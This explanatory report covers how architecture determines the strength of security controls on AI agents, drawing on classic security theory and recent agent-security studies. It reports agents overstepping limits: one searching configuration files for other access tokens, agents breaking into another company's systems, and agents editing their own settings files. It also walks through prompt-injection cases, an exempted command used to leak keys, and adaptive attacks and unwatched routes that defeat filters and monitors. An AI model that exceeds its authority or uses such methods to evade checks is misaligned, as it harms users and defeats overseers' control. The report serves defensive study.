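# How System Architecture Affects the Security Controls Placed on AI Agents

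## What an agent's controls are and what surrounds them

An AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal. The tools let it open files, run commands, read web pages, send messages or move money. The software around the model, called the agent runtime or harness, builds the text the model receives, carries out the model's tool calls, and stores whatever the agent keeps between sessions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are agents for coding. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant released in November 2025, is an agent that connects a model to its user's files, email, calendar and accounts.

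An AI agent can do damage, so its builders add security controls, which are mechanisms that prevent, limit or detect harmful actions. Common controls include permission rules, approval prompts, sandboxes, filters and monitors. Every control operates within an architecture, which is how the system is divided into components, what each component may see and do, and how the components connect. This raises the questions of whether a good control can protect a badly structured system and how much security a sound structure adds.

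Practitioners disagree about where to focus security effort. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* holds that content filters and other runtime protections cannot make up for giving an agent unlimited scope. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) goes further and argues that builders should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce every security rule outside it. The paper also considers the opposing argument that model-level defences can cut successful attacks substantially, while restrictions on the system take engineering time, slow it down and reduce the number of tasks completed. Part of this dispute is empirical and depends on where in the system each control operates.

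### One pass through the loop

Take an assistant that reads its user's email and files and can send messages. The user writes: find the date of the plumber's visit in my inbox and tell Dana. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, set out the loop that OpenClaw and similar agents run, and the request passes through it like this:

1. The runtime assembles the input. It joins the agent's standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools, notes from memory, the earlier conversation and the new request into one list of messages.
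2. The model processes the list and proposes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here it names the inbox search and the word "plumber".
3. The runtime parses that text and executes the call. The model itself touches nothing; the runtime contacts the mail server with the user's credentials.
4. The result, here the full text of three emails, goes onto the end of the same list, and the runtime calls the model again.

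On the next pass, the model proposes a message to Dana, and the runtime sends it. The loop ends when the model signals that it is done or the runtime reaches its step limit. In symbols, the list M starts as the system prompt and the user's request. On each pass, the runtime computes x = LLM(M) and appends x to M, along with the tool's result if x is a tool call.

The list normally grows throughout a run, so the text of all three emails is still in the model's input when the model chooses whom to message and what to write. The tool call has no effect until the runtime executes it, so ordinary program code can block it before then.

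### Where each control sits

| Control | Position on the loop | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Inside the model, before any request arrives | Developers train the model to rank the user's instructions above text in an email |
| Input filter | Between incoming content and the model's context | A classifier scans each email for planted instructions |
| Permission rule | Between proposal and execution | A rule allows inbox searches and refuses deletions |
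| Human approval | Between proposal and execution | The runtime displays the message to Dana and waits for a click |
| Sandbox | Around execution | The file tool can reach one folder and nothing else |
| Egress control | At the network's edge | The assistant can contact the mail server and no other address |
| Monitor | Beside the loop, on inputs, actions or logs | A second model compares the proposed message with the user's request |
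| Log | Alongside the loop and after it | The runtime records each call, its arguments and its result |

Products combine several of these controls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an input filter that scans web pages, file contents and command output, and adds a warning to the model's context when something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. Fixed rules allow searches, file reads and edits inside the project folder. A language model acting as a classifier approves or blocks shell commands, web requests and most other actions before they run. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier directly, and the tool results so that instructions planted in them cannot reach it directly.

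The classifier replaces human approval. According to Anthropic, users were already accepting 93% of the prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports the switch from prompts to the classifier on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

What a control can catch depends on its position. Filters on inputs and outputs are the most widely deployed defence, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), but they check the wording of a text and miss attacks that depend on its meaning. A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. IronClaw, a security-focused relative of OpenClaw, sandboxes tools it calls directly, but not those it calls through a separate tool server, while Nvidia's NemoClaw sandboxes the whole agent. Microsoft wants program code, rather than the model, to decide when to ask for approval, since hostile text can persuade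 a model not to ask. Logs don't prevent attacks, and they help an investigator only if the agent cannot rewrite them, so *SoK* (2026) recommends append-only logs on another machine.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Suppose one of the three emails comes from a stranger and contains an instruction to forward the user's tax file to an outside address. If the model complies, the runtime will use the user's credentials to execute a call the user never wanted. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the model follows them. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system, only a way to put text where the agent will find it. *Not what you've signed up for* described the attack against working applications in February 2023.

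*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why nobody has fixed prompt injection. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the program's own command separate from the form's contents, so the database never interprets the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark some passages as data, train the model to give them less weight, or scan for suspicious phrases. These measures make attacks harder, but none of them fully separates instructions from data. David C calls the model an "inherently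 confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that even with better training, agents would often have to follow instructions they find along the way. For example, an agent that calls a web service has to follow the service's documentation to do its job. A model that obeyed nothing in its data would still not be safe, because false data can do harm without giving instructions. The assistant might copy a fraudulent account number from an invoice into a payment. Extrapolating from a long run of broken defences, the paper conjectures, without proof, that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data.

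### Three sources of a harmful action

Harm can come from an outside attacker, a model's mistake, or a model that exceeds its authority in pursuing its goal. As an example of a mistake, Anthropic describes an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a private one and misjudges how far the damage will spread. In a case of exceeding authority, one of Anthropic's agents met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking the user for permission.

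Anthropic distinguishes an overeager model, which is trying to help, from a misaligned model, which has a goal of its own, and wrote that it did not see such misalignment in practice. The distinction has limited importance for the design of controls, because both kinds of model exceed what the user authorised. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, agents broke into another company's systems while working on their evaluation tasks, with no attacker directing them.

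A filter that searches for planted instructions is useless against mistakes and overreach, because neither involves planted instructions. A rule on actions covers more cases. If the assistant cannot send files to unknown addresses, the reason it tried doesn't matter. Some causes are still more likely than others to get past a control. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, worries more about injection than about accidents, and there is a good argument for this. An attacker looks for gaps in a control, while a mistake gets through one only by chance, though a capable model trying to finish its task may also look for gaps.

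### What counts as poor structure

A reviewer can check whether a system is poorly structured by asking five questions about it, and can answer most of them from the code, the configuration or a short test.

In the email assistant, text from strangers enters the same context from which the model chooses its actions. Pirch and colleagues found the same arrangement in all four agents they examined: OpenClaw, IronClaw, NemoClaw and the deliberately small Nanobot. The arrangement is convenient because the model can use anything it has read, but it also lets one tool's output steer the next tool's call.

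If every output of an agent with one broad credential were hostile, the agent could do whatever its user can. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with operating systems and found that, by default, the model's output runs with the user's full authority, whether it stems from a request or from a downloaded file. Sub-agents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task, inherited all of their parent agent's permissions. Microsoft's remedy is to give each agent an identity separate from its user's, so that administrators can narrow its permissions and trace its actions.

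An agent may be able to edit the code or settings that restrain it. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI each wrote to their own settings file when Li and colleagues ran them with permission checks bypassed, though the test did not show that the programs then adopted the change. The same concern applies to logs and to any file where a monitor stores its verdicts.

To find out whether a check can be bypassed, a reviewer has to list every way of producing the effect it restricts and see whether the check covers them all. For example, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but the shell tool could still write outside it.

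Finally, an agent that serves several people may let one person's request reach another's conversations, memory or files. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each person a separate session store and workspace.

These defects weaken controls in different ways. A second route or an editable settings file can completely defeat even a well-written permission rule. Shared context can let an attacker steer the agent, and a broad credential lets the attacker take more.

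Li and colleagues also tried to count what is missing by looking in agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found 65 absent and another 26 "degraded", meaning the function exists but its protection depends on the model's compliance or on a check that another path bypasses. They consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict because the system appears protected. The totals deserve some caution because 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design, and a missing debugger counts as much as a missing privilege boundary.

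### Measuring a defence

Restrictions can also stop an agent from doing its work, so researchers measure both attack success rate and utility. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes with its defences in place.

Many of the figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues built from 97 simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks (*AgentDojo*, 2024). It pairs tasks with attackers' goals and plants the attackers' instructions in the data that the agent reads. The benchmark had 629 pairs at first, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900. Ordinary code inspects the final state of the mailbox or account to see which goals the agent met.

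Attack success rate and utility mean little on their own. An agent that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of zero and a utility of zero. A low attack success rate may also reflect incompetence. Debenedetti and colleagues found that weaker models tended to be harder to attack, probably because they often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

The rate also depends on who is attacking. A fixed set of attacks shows only whether a defence stops those attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works, changes the attack to counter it and uses considerable resources on the search. An approximation that takes less effort is to run several attacks on each case and count the case as a failure if any succeeds.

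Scores on the fixed attacks can overstate how well a defence works. *AutoDojo* (2026) automatically searches for new injections, which usually succeed more often than the fixed attacks against defences that stop the fixed ones. Changing the tasks and attacks can also raise the success rate. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, let through 1.9% of attacks on AgentDojo and more than four times that share on the newer benchmark *AgentDyn* (2026).

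### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a system's structure determines if a control works. Security theory describes what a control requires. For instance, a reference monitor, the component that checks requests against a policy, must check every request. The theory doesn't measure how often real systems fall short. For layered defences, one can calculate how much another control adds if its failures are independent of the others', and tests can show whether they are. Designs with stated guarantees rule out certain actions altogether, provided that their assumptions hold and the policy is correct.

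Experiments that change the architecture but keep the same model come closest to isolating the architecture's effect, though only for the tasks and attacks tested. Penetration tests, in which researchers attack agents in use, show that a vulnerability exists but provide little evidence of how often an attack would work. Pirch and colleagues, for example, counted an attack as successful if one of three attempts succeeded. Li and colleagues replaced the model with a script in some runs, which shows whether the runtime blocks an action regardless of what a model does. In other runs, they let a real model choose its actions and ran each test five times. Even five identical outcomes are statistically compatible with a true rate of 57% for that outcome.

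Incident reports describe control failures that had real consequences, but they cover only the failures that someone noticed and disclosed, and they rarely include the attempts that a control stopped. Field measurements can show how many people run agents with broad permissions or without a sandbox, but not how many of them came to harm.

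## What computer security theory says a control depends on

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Any of them could run their own programs on the machine that held everyone else's data, and the operating systems of the time could not stop a malicious user. A panel of specialists studied the problem, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out its conclusions. Agent developers today face much the same problem, because the runtime takes requests from a component whose behaviour nobody can guarantee.

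### The reference monitor's three conditions

The panel based its plan on the reference monitor. This component checks every request a program makes for data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. The list works like a grid, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the allowed operations in the cells. For the request about the plumber's visit, the email assistant's row would contain "search" under the inbox, "send to Dana" under outgoing mail and nothing under the tax folder.

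Anderson wrote that the mechanism that enforces the grid must be tamper-proof, must always be invoked, and must be small enough to analyse and test completely. An agent's permission check can fail if any one of these conditions is not met, even if the check itself contains no mistake.

Suppose the runtime asks for approval before every message to a new address but doesn't check calendar invitations, which can also carry text to strangers. The user's tax figures could then be sent out in an invitation, even though the approval prompt works every time it appears. Anderson added that if a system exempts some programs from checking, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and verifiable. By this reasoning, IronClaw's security also depends on the code of the tools it leaves outside its sandbox.

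An attacker can tamper with the check's data as well as its code. If the assistant keeps its list of approved addresses in a file that its own file tool can edit, a planted instruction can make the assistant add the attacker's address. The check then finds that address on the list and lets the message through, as it was designed to.

The control must be small so that people can verify that the other two conditions hold. Anderson's second volume equates "small enough" with being capable of proof. A programmer can read every line of a check that looks up a recipient in a list, but a check for dangerous shell commands has to cover everything a shell can do, and nobody can be confident that it does.

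Anderson's example was a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, which met none of the three requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the register's check suspended. The operating system could not serve as the monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. The same design recurs when an agent passes an approved request to a tool with far wider powers.

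The report considered it unlikely that security could be added to such systems later. It said a secure query system might run on a similar machine if the query program checked every reference to the database and users could only submit queries, though someone might still have planted a backdoor in the underlying software. The same exception applies to agents, because a builder has fewer routes to check when an agent has a few fixed tools than when it has a general-purpose shell.

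### Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Two of them, complete mediation and economy of mechanism, match Anderson's requirements that the check always run and stay small. The paper also advises designers to be sceptical of any system that remembers the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed. An "always allow" button on an approval prompt stores such a result. The user may have clicked it for a harmless message to Dana, and the approval still applies after a stranger's email has entered the agent's context.

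The other six principles also have direct uses in agents.

| Principle | Requirement | Example in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule grants it | The runtime blocks every tool that is not on its list |
| Least privilege | Give each program only the permissions its job needs | An assistant looking up an appointment cannot open the tax folder |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys that different parties hold | A large payment needs the agent's request and a manager's confirmation |
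| Least common mechanism | Minimise what users share | Each person's assistant has its own memory store |
| Open design | Rely on protected keys, not on a secret design | The permission rules still hold after an attacker has read them |
| Psychological acceptability | Make correct use easy and routine | An approval prompt shows the recipient and the attachment in plain words |

The argument for fail-safe defaults is that they make mistakes easier to notice. If a programmer forgets to put a harmless tool on a list of allowed tools, the agent fails at a task and somebody complains. But a dangerous command missing from a list of forbidden ones goes unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

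Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings", not as absolute rules. A violation marks a place to examine, and a reviewer may find that the designer has dealt with the danger some other way. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned against concentrating on mechanisms that seem logically impossible to defeat. A secure system has to prevent all unauthorised use, so its designer must anticipate every threat, and one such mechanism can create false confidence in the rest of the system.

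### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits what a program can do, but a program can still misuse the permissions it needs. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and choose a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there. One customer chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, for the output. Because the compiler had the necessary permission, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

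The operating system checked the request against the compiler's authority instead of the customer's. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) similarly defines the agent version of this problem as occurring when an agent accesses a resource for a user, and the agent is permitted to access it but the user is not. In the paper's example, an employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does.

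One remedy is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access a particular object. A customer who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and would not have one for the billing file. Running the agent with the employee's permissions would also stop the salary request.

Neither remedy is enough against the stranger's email that tells the assistant to forward a tax file. The user is allowed to open the file and to send email, so a check of the user's rights would approve both steps. This case fits the definition of a confused deputy in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), in which the agent has the authority but the user did not intend this use of it. A capability helps only if somebody issues it for the task at hand, so that an assistant looking up a plumber's visit never receives one for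 the tax file.

The purpose of a permission can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user authorises an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the read-only restriction, and the sub-agent's payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can confirm who called it, but it cannot detect that text in an email led the agent beyond what the user authorised. *Delegation Without Trust* would require a cryptographic trail from each agent's authority back to a person's grant. The service could then refuse the payment because the original grant covered only reading.

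### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants to be sure the program's owner never learns it. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

Lampson listed several ways a program could leak the data. It could store the data until the program's owner next ran it, write the data to a file or send it in a message. It could encode a few bits in the amount of its bill, which the owner has to see. It could also vary how heavily it used the machine, so that another program could decode the data by measuring the slowdown. He called the bill a legitimate channel, and the slowdown a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information.

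A program cannot leak data if it remembers nothing and calls no other program, but Lampson considered these restrictions impractical. He instead required that every program called by a confined program be either trusted or confined too. The customer would also have to control the inputs to both legitimate and covert channels, for instance by calculating the bill from published prices. If that was too burdensome, the customer could accept a leak and limit its rate.

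The email assistant has a memory, calls outside services and writes free text, so it is far from confined. Suppose the plumber planted the malicious instruction and the user asks the assistant to reply to the plumber. The reply goes to a permitted address, but it can include a figure from the tax file.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) offers a proof of a similar limit for agents that delegate work. A monitor that checks permissions but not the content or quantity of the data cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is authorised and observable from outside. Narrower permissions can still stop the agent from sending data to unauthorised destinations. *DelegateGuard* concludes that builders need to combine permissions with content monitoring and with declassification, an explicit decision to release particular data. Information flow control, which labels data and restricts where it may go, addresses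 the same gap.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies these ideas by dividing an agent into trusted and untrusted parts. The trusted computing base (TCB), meaning the parts that must work correctly for security to hold, contains the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor. The model, most tools and everything the tools return are outside the TCB. A user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can expand it.

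The security argument is meant to hold whatever causes a harmful action, and even if the model changes. This requires the trusted parts to stay secure even if the model attacks them, just as an operating system has to handle any request from a hostile program.

According to the paper, explicit policies have practical advantages. People can read the rules behind a decision, and software can check them against a specification. Tightening a policy is also predictable, because removing an action from the permitted set leaves all the earlier prohibitions in place if the enforcement stays the same. Retraining a model doesn't give this assurance, since training that corrects one behaviour can disturb another.

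Some critics expect capable models to break out of any such enclosure, and the paper responds by citing a recent incident. It also describes problems that would remain even if models could not escape.

### Policies that change with the task

The permissions an agent needs depend on what the user types, whereas a phone app does roughly the same job every day, so its developer can decide its permissions in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user asking a browser agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers manage code. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and gives it no other access to GitLab or to the user's browser session.

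The user then asks for a summary of the issue. The agent no longer needs to write anything, but it may need to read more. The runtime could clear the agent's context and work out a new policy from the new request alone. This is secure, but it discards what the agent has learned. If the runtime keeps the context, text from strangers may influence the policy meant to restrain the agent.

How hard it is to restrict an agent depends on the range of its tasks. The owner of an agent that only files invoices can write its policy once, as a phone developer does. A general assistant is harder to restrict because whether an action is right can depend on the request. Some prohibitions, such as a ban on altering the log, still make sense for nearly every task.

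A control also depends on translating the user's words into a policy that a program can enforce. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that existing tools enforce a given policy well, but that systems for writing the policy usually leave the translation to a language model and do not check the result. A correct translation would permit and forbid exactly what the user's words do in every situation the system can reach. Nobody can fully test for that, because an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" doesn't specify which data is sensitive. The monitor can therefore guarantee only that the agent follows the policy as written.

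### The gap between a wish and an action

A policy expresses what people care about, but the monitor may have to enforce it on actions that reveal little about their purpose. Security researchers call this the semantic gap. For example, an operating system can control which folders a browser writes to, but it lacks the information to decide which cookies the browser should send to which website.

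In the email assistant, the message to Dana and the stolen tax file both go to the mail server, so an egress control that permits only that server allows both. A check in the messaging tool can examine the recipient and the attachment, but it doesn't stop a shell command from sending mail without that tool. Low-level checks cover more routes but have less information than high-level checks, which cover only their own route.

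Builders can narrow the gap by choosing a better place for the check. A rule about a browser agent's clicks and keystrokes would make little sense, because the same click can open a page or delete an account. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, which show what the agent is asking the site to do. This approach relies on information from the website's developers. A general-purpose agent also uses shells, files and other services, and each needs its own suitable place for a check.

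### A language model as the monitor

Using a second language model as the monitor might avoid both problems, because it can interpret a request in context, but Christodorescu and colleagues object that a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time leaves 1% for attackers to exploit. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it again.

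Removing the randomness would not solve the problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still give a wrong answer when an attacker changes the input. Security engineers accept some uncertainty in cryptography, where an attacker could in principle guess a key, but they can calculate a bound on the attacker's chance of success from assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are. They have no such bound for a language model, and no precise specification of what it should allow.

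This rules out a guarantee that rests on the model alone, but a model that catches many bad actions can still reduce harm. Ordinary code also has bugs, as GCOS III demonstrated, but programmers can specify what a small piece of code should do and verify that it does it. Nobody knows how to do the same for a language model. If the model writes the policy and ordinary code enforces it, the enforcement is predictable, but any errors the model made remain in the policy.

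### Checks that pass separately and fail together

Even with a clear policy and reliable code, a check can fail because it lacks information about the rest of the system. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 and agent B can spend $60,000. Each agent has access only to its own records and acts independently. Suppose a check compares each payment with the total budget. Both payments pass, but together they exceed the budget by $5,000. Database researchers call this kind of error write skew.

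A more careful check inside either agent would not help, because each check gives the right answer for the records it has. Sterling's repair changes the structure so that the agents can only propose payments, and a single component with access to the whole budget decides whether to make them. Sterling calls this component a meta-agent, but it decides by running a checklist in ordinary code.

| Event | Separate checks | One component with the full budget |
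|---|---|---|
| A proposes $45,000 | 45,000 ≤ 100,000, so A pays | 0 + 45,000 ≤ 100,000, so it pays |
| B proposes $60,000 | 60,000 ≤ 100,000, so B pays | 45,000 + 60,000 > 100,000, so it refuses |
| Total spent | $105,000 | $45,000 |

If B's proposal arrived first, the component would make B's payment and refuse A's. Splitting the budget in advance would also prevent overspending, but it is less flexible. If A and B each had $50,000, B could not make its payment even if A spent nothing.

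Sterling proves that the design preserves its declared rules whatever the agents propose, including proposals caused by prompt injection. The proof does not show that the rules are the right ones. For example, a $45,000 payment to a fraudster is within the budget. The proof also assumes that the system has no other way to spend the money, so an agent with the company's card details could still overspend. Sterling expects real software to have bugs and recommends additional monitoring for the behaviour that the proof excludes.

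Reviewing an agent's permissions one at a time can miss what they allow in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) identifies two such gaps. The first is gatekeeping, where an agent has no access to sensitive data but can approve someone else's access. The second is composition, where what an agent can do includes what it can lead other agents to do.

Saltzer and Schroeder asked how one could tell whether a user named O'Hara had any way to access a file. The answer depends on more than O'Hara's current permissions, because O'Hara might be able to change them, or to change who can change them. The same question applies to an agent that approves access requests, even if its own permissions look harmless.

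As an example of composition, suppose the email assistant can write to a shared notes folder, and a payments agent reads the folder for instructions. The assistant cannot pay anyone and the payments agent never reads email from strangers, so someone reviewing either agent's permissions alone might find nothing wrong. Together, however, the agents could let a stranger trigger a payment by emailing the assistant instructions that it copies into the folder.

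Parisel's method looks for such paths by drawing a graph of the agents. It draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly, and if the connection spans enough of the organisation to matter. The span between two resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D+1)

where D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both resources, counting the whole organisation as 0, and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. Suppose the notes folder belongs to the office department and the payments agent also reads a ledger in the finance department, with F = 1.5. The smallest unit containing both is the whole organisation, so d = 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If both were in one department directly below the top level, d would be about 0.19. A security team that set its threshold at 0.5 would get an arrow in the first case and none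 in the second. It would then count the payments agent's powers as part of the assistant's effective reach.

As Parisel acknowledges, the arrow shows that a path is possible, not that anything has travelled along it. The security team chooses the threshold, and the method treats every direct communication link as two-way, so it may flag many harmless pairs. The method is most useful for deciding which connections to examine or require approval for.

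This theory gives conditions under which a control can hold, but it does not show how often real agents meet them. A reviewer who finds an unchecked route or an editable policy has found a way for the control to fail, even if no one has used it. An unsuccessful attack is less informative. Anderson wrote that a system's security remains unknown when a penetration team fails to break in.

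## When adding layers of defence helps

No single control is certain to hold, so builders usually install several, an approach called defence in depth. Its supporters argue that any layer may fail through a bug, a bad setting or an unforeseen attack, so an attacker should have to get past every layer before doing harm. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the usual reasoning as "if one detector misses, another may catch". AI companies combine measures that prevent attacks, detect them and limit the damage, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Microsoft, for example, hardens its system prompts, uses a technique called spotlighting to set untrusted text apart, and runs a detector called Prompt Shields.

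How much an extra layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the layers already there.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent. All three then miss the same attack with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so 0.1% of attacks get through.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks share a property that defeats all three layers. For example, the layers might all search for instructions, and these attacks might contain none. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall: that 5%, plus about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. The joint miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5%, which is fifty times the earlier figure. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one weakness defeats several controls at once.

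| | Independent layers | Layers with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer alone misses | 10% | 10% |
| All three miss | 0.1% | about 5% |
| At least one success in 20 independent attempts | about 2% | about 64% |

The last row equals 1 − (1 − p)^20, where p is the joint miss rate. The first row is the same in both columns, so a builder who tests each layer separately cannot tell which column describes the system.

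For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With two layers that each miss 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. Both layers miss 1% of attacks if ρ is 0, 5.5% if it is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1, at which point the second layer adds nothing. A correlated layer can still be worth having. In the example with the shared weakness, three layers halve the misses of one. The mistake is to multiply the miss rates and expect a thousandth.

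Multiplying the layers' failure rates also overstates the protection if an attacker can work on one layer at a time. *STACK* (2025) examines a pipeline with one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer, and notes that some providers let outsiders query their moderation classifier separately from the model. An attacker guessing blindly against three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would need about 1,000 attempts on average. If the attacker could test each layer separately, and the solutions still worked when combined, about 30 attempts in total would be enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite an experiment in which researchers defeated a pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence.

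False alarms accumulate too. Three independent layers that each block 5% of legitimate requests will together block 14%.

### The least-watched route

These calculations assume that every attack meets every layer, but attackers can choose their route. Suppose a monitor on the email assistant inspects messages and file uploads, which make up 99% of the assistant's traffic, and catches 99% of the harmful ones, but doesn't inspect calendar invitations, which make up the other 1%. If harmful actions were split across these routes in the same proportions as ordinary traffic, the monitor would catch 98% of them. An attacker who knows about the gap will use invitations every time, and the monitor will catch none of the attacks. Against an informed attacker, a monitor is only as effective as it is on its weakest route, and adding layers to the other routes doesn't help.

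*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real vulnerability in Claude Code. The agent required human approval for many shell commands that can send data to unknown addresses, but its developers had exempted one network diagnostic command. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent use that command to leak secret keys without asking for approval.

A model's own resistance to attack also varies with the environment it works in. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards cut the last figure by about a quarter, to 57.1%. A company that uses one agent for both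 kinds of work has to plan for the higher figures.

### Filters and guard models under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, from automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The defences were of four kinds:

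| Kind of defence | Example | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Above 95%, against as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96%, against 2% for fixed attacks |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Detectors | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret checks | MELON | 76% without knowledge of the defence, 95% with it |

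MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the same tool call appears in both runs. This assumes that a call made without the user's request must have come from the data. The automated search got past this check most of the time, even with no information that MELON was in use.

The attacks also kept working when Nasr and colleagues combined several detectors. Many successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, and a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of legitimate text. The detectors therefore shared a weakness even though different companies had built them.

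These results are for a very strong attacker. In the search against the detectors, the attacker received each detector's verdict and confidence score, which a real attacker may not have. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences, so the success rates cannot be used to rank them. They still recommend detectors as a low-overhead way to stop unsophisticated attacks.

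*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts a later case involving Claude Code, a widely used product. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the product's automatic approval mode. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that particular system and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries, without asking the model to do anything harmful. Both results can be correct because his attack was not among the 72 scenarios.

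### Attacking the whole stack

Nasr and colleagues mostly attacked one defence at a time, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled seven and measured what the combination added. They studied jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful content out of a model, so their results apply only indirectly to agents. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model. They chose it because defences must sometimes fail before anyone can measure whether they fail together.

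The seven layers looked varied: a filter for improbable text, a statistic for odd characters, two probes that read the model's internal activations, a guard model that classifies prompts and answers, a cautionary system prompt, and a method that runs altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote. An automated search that adapted to the defences it faced tried to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests.

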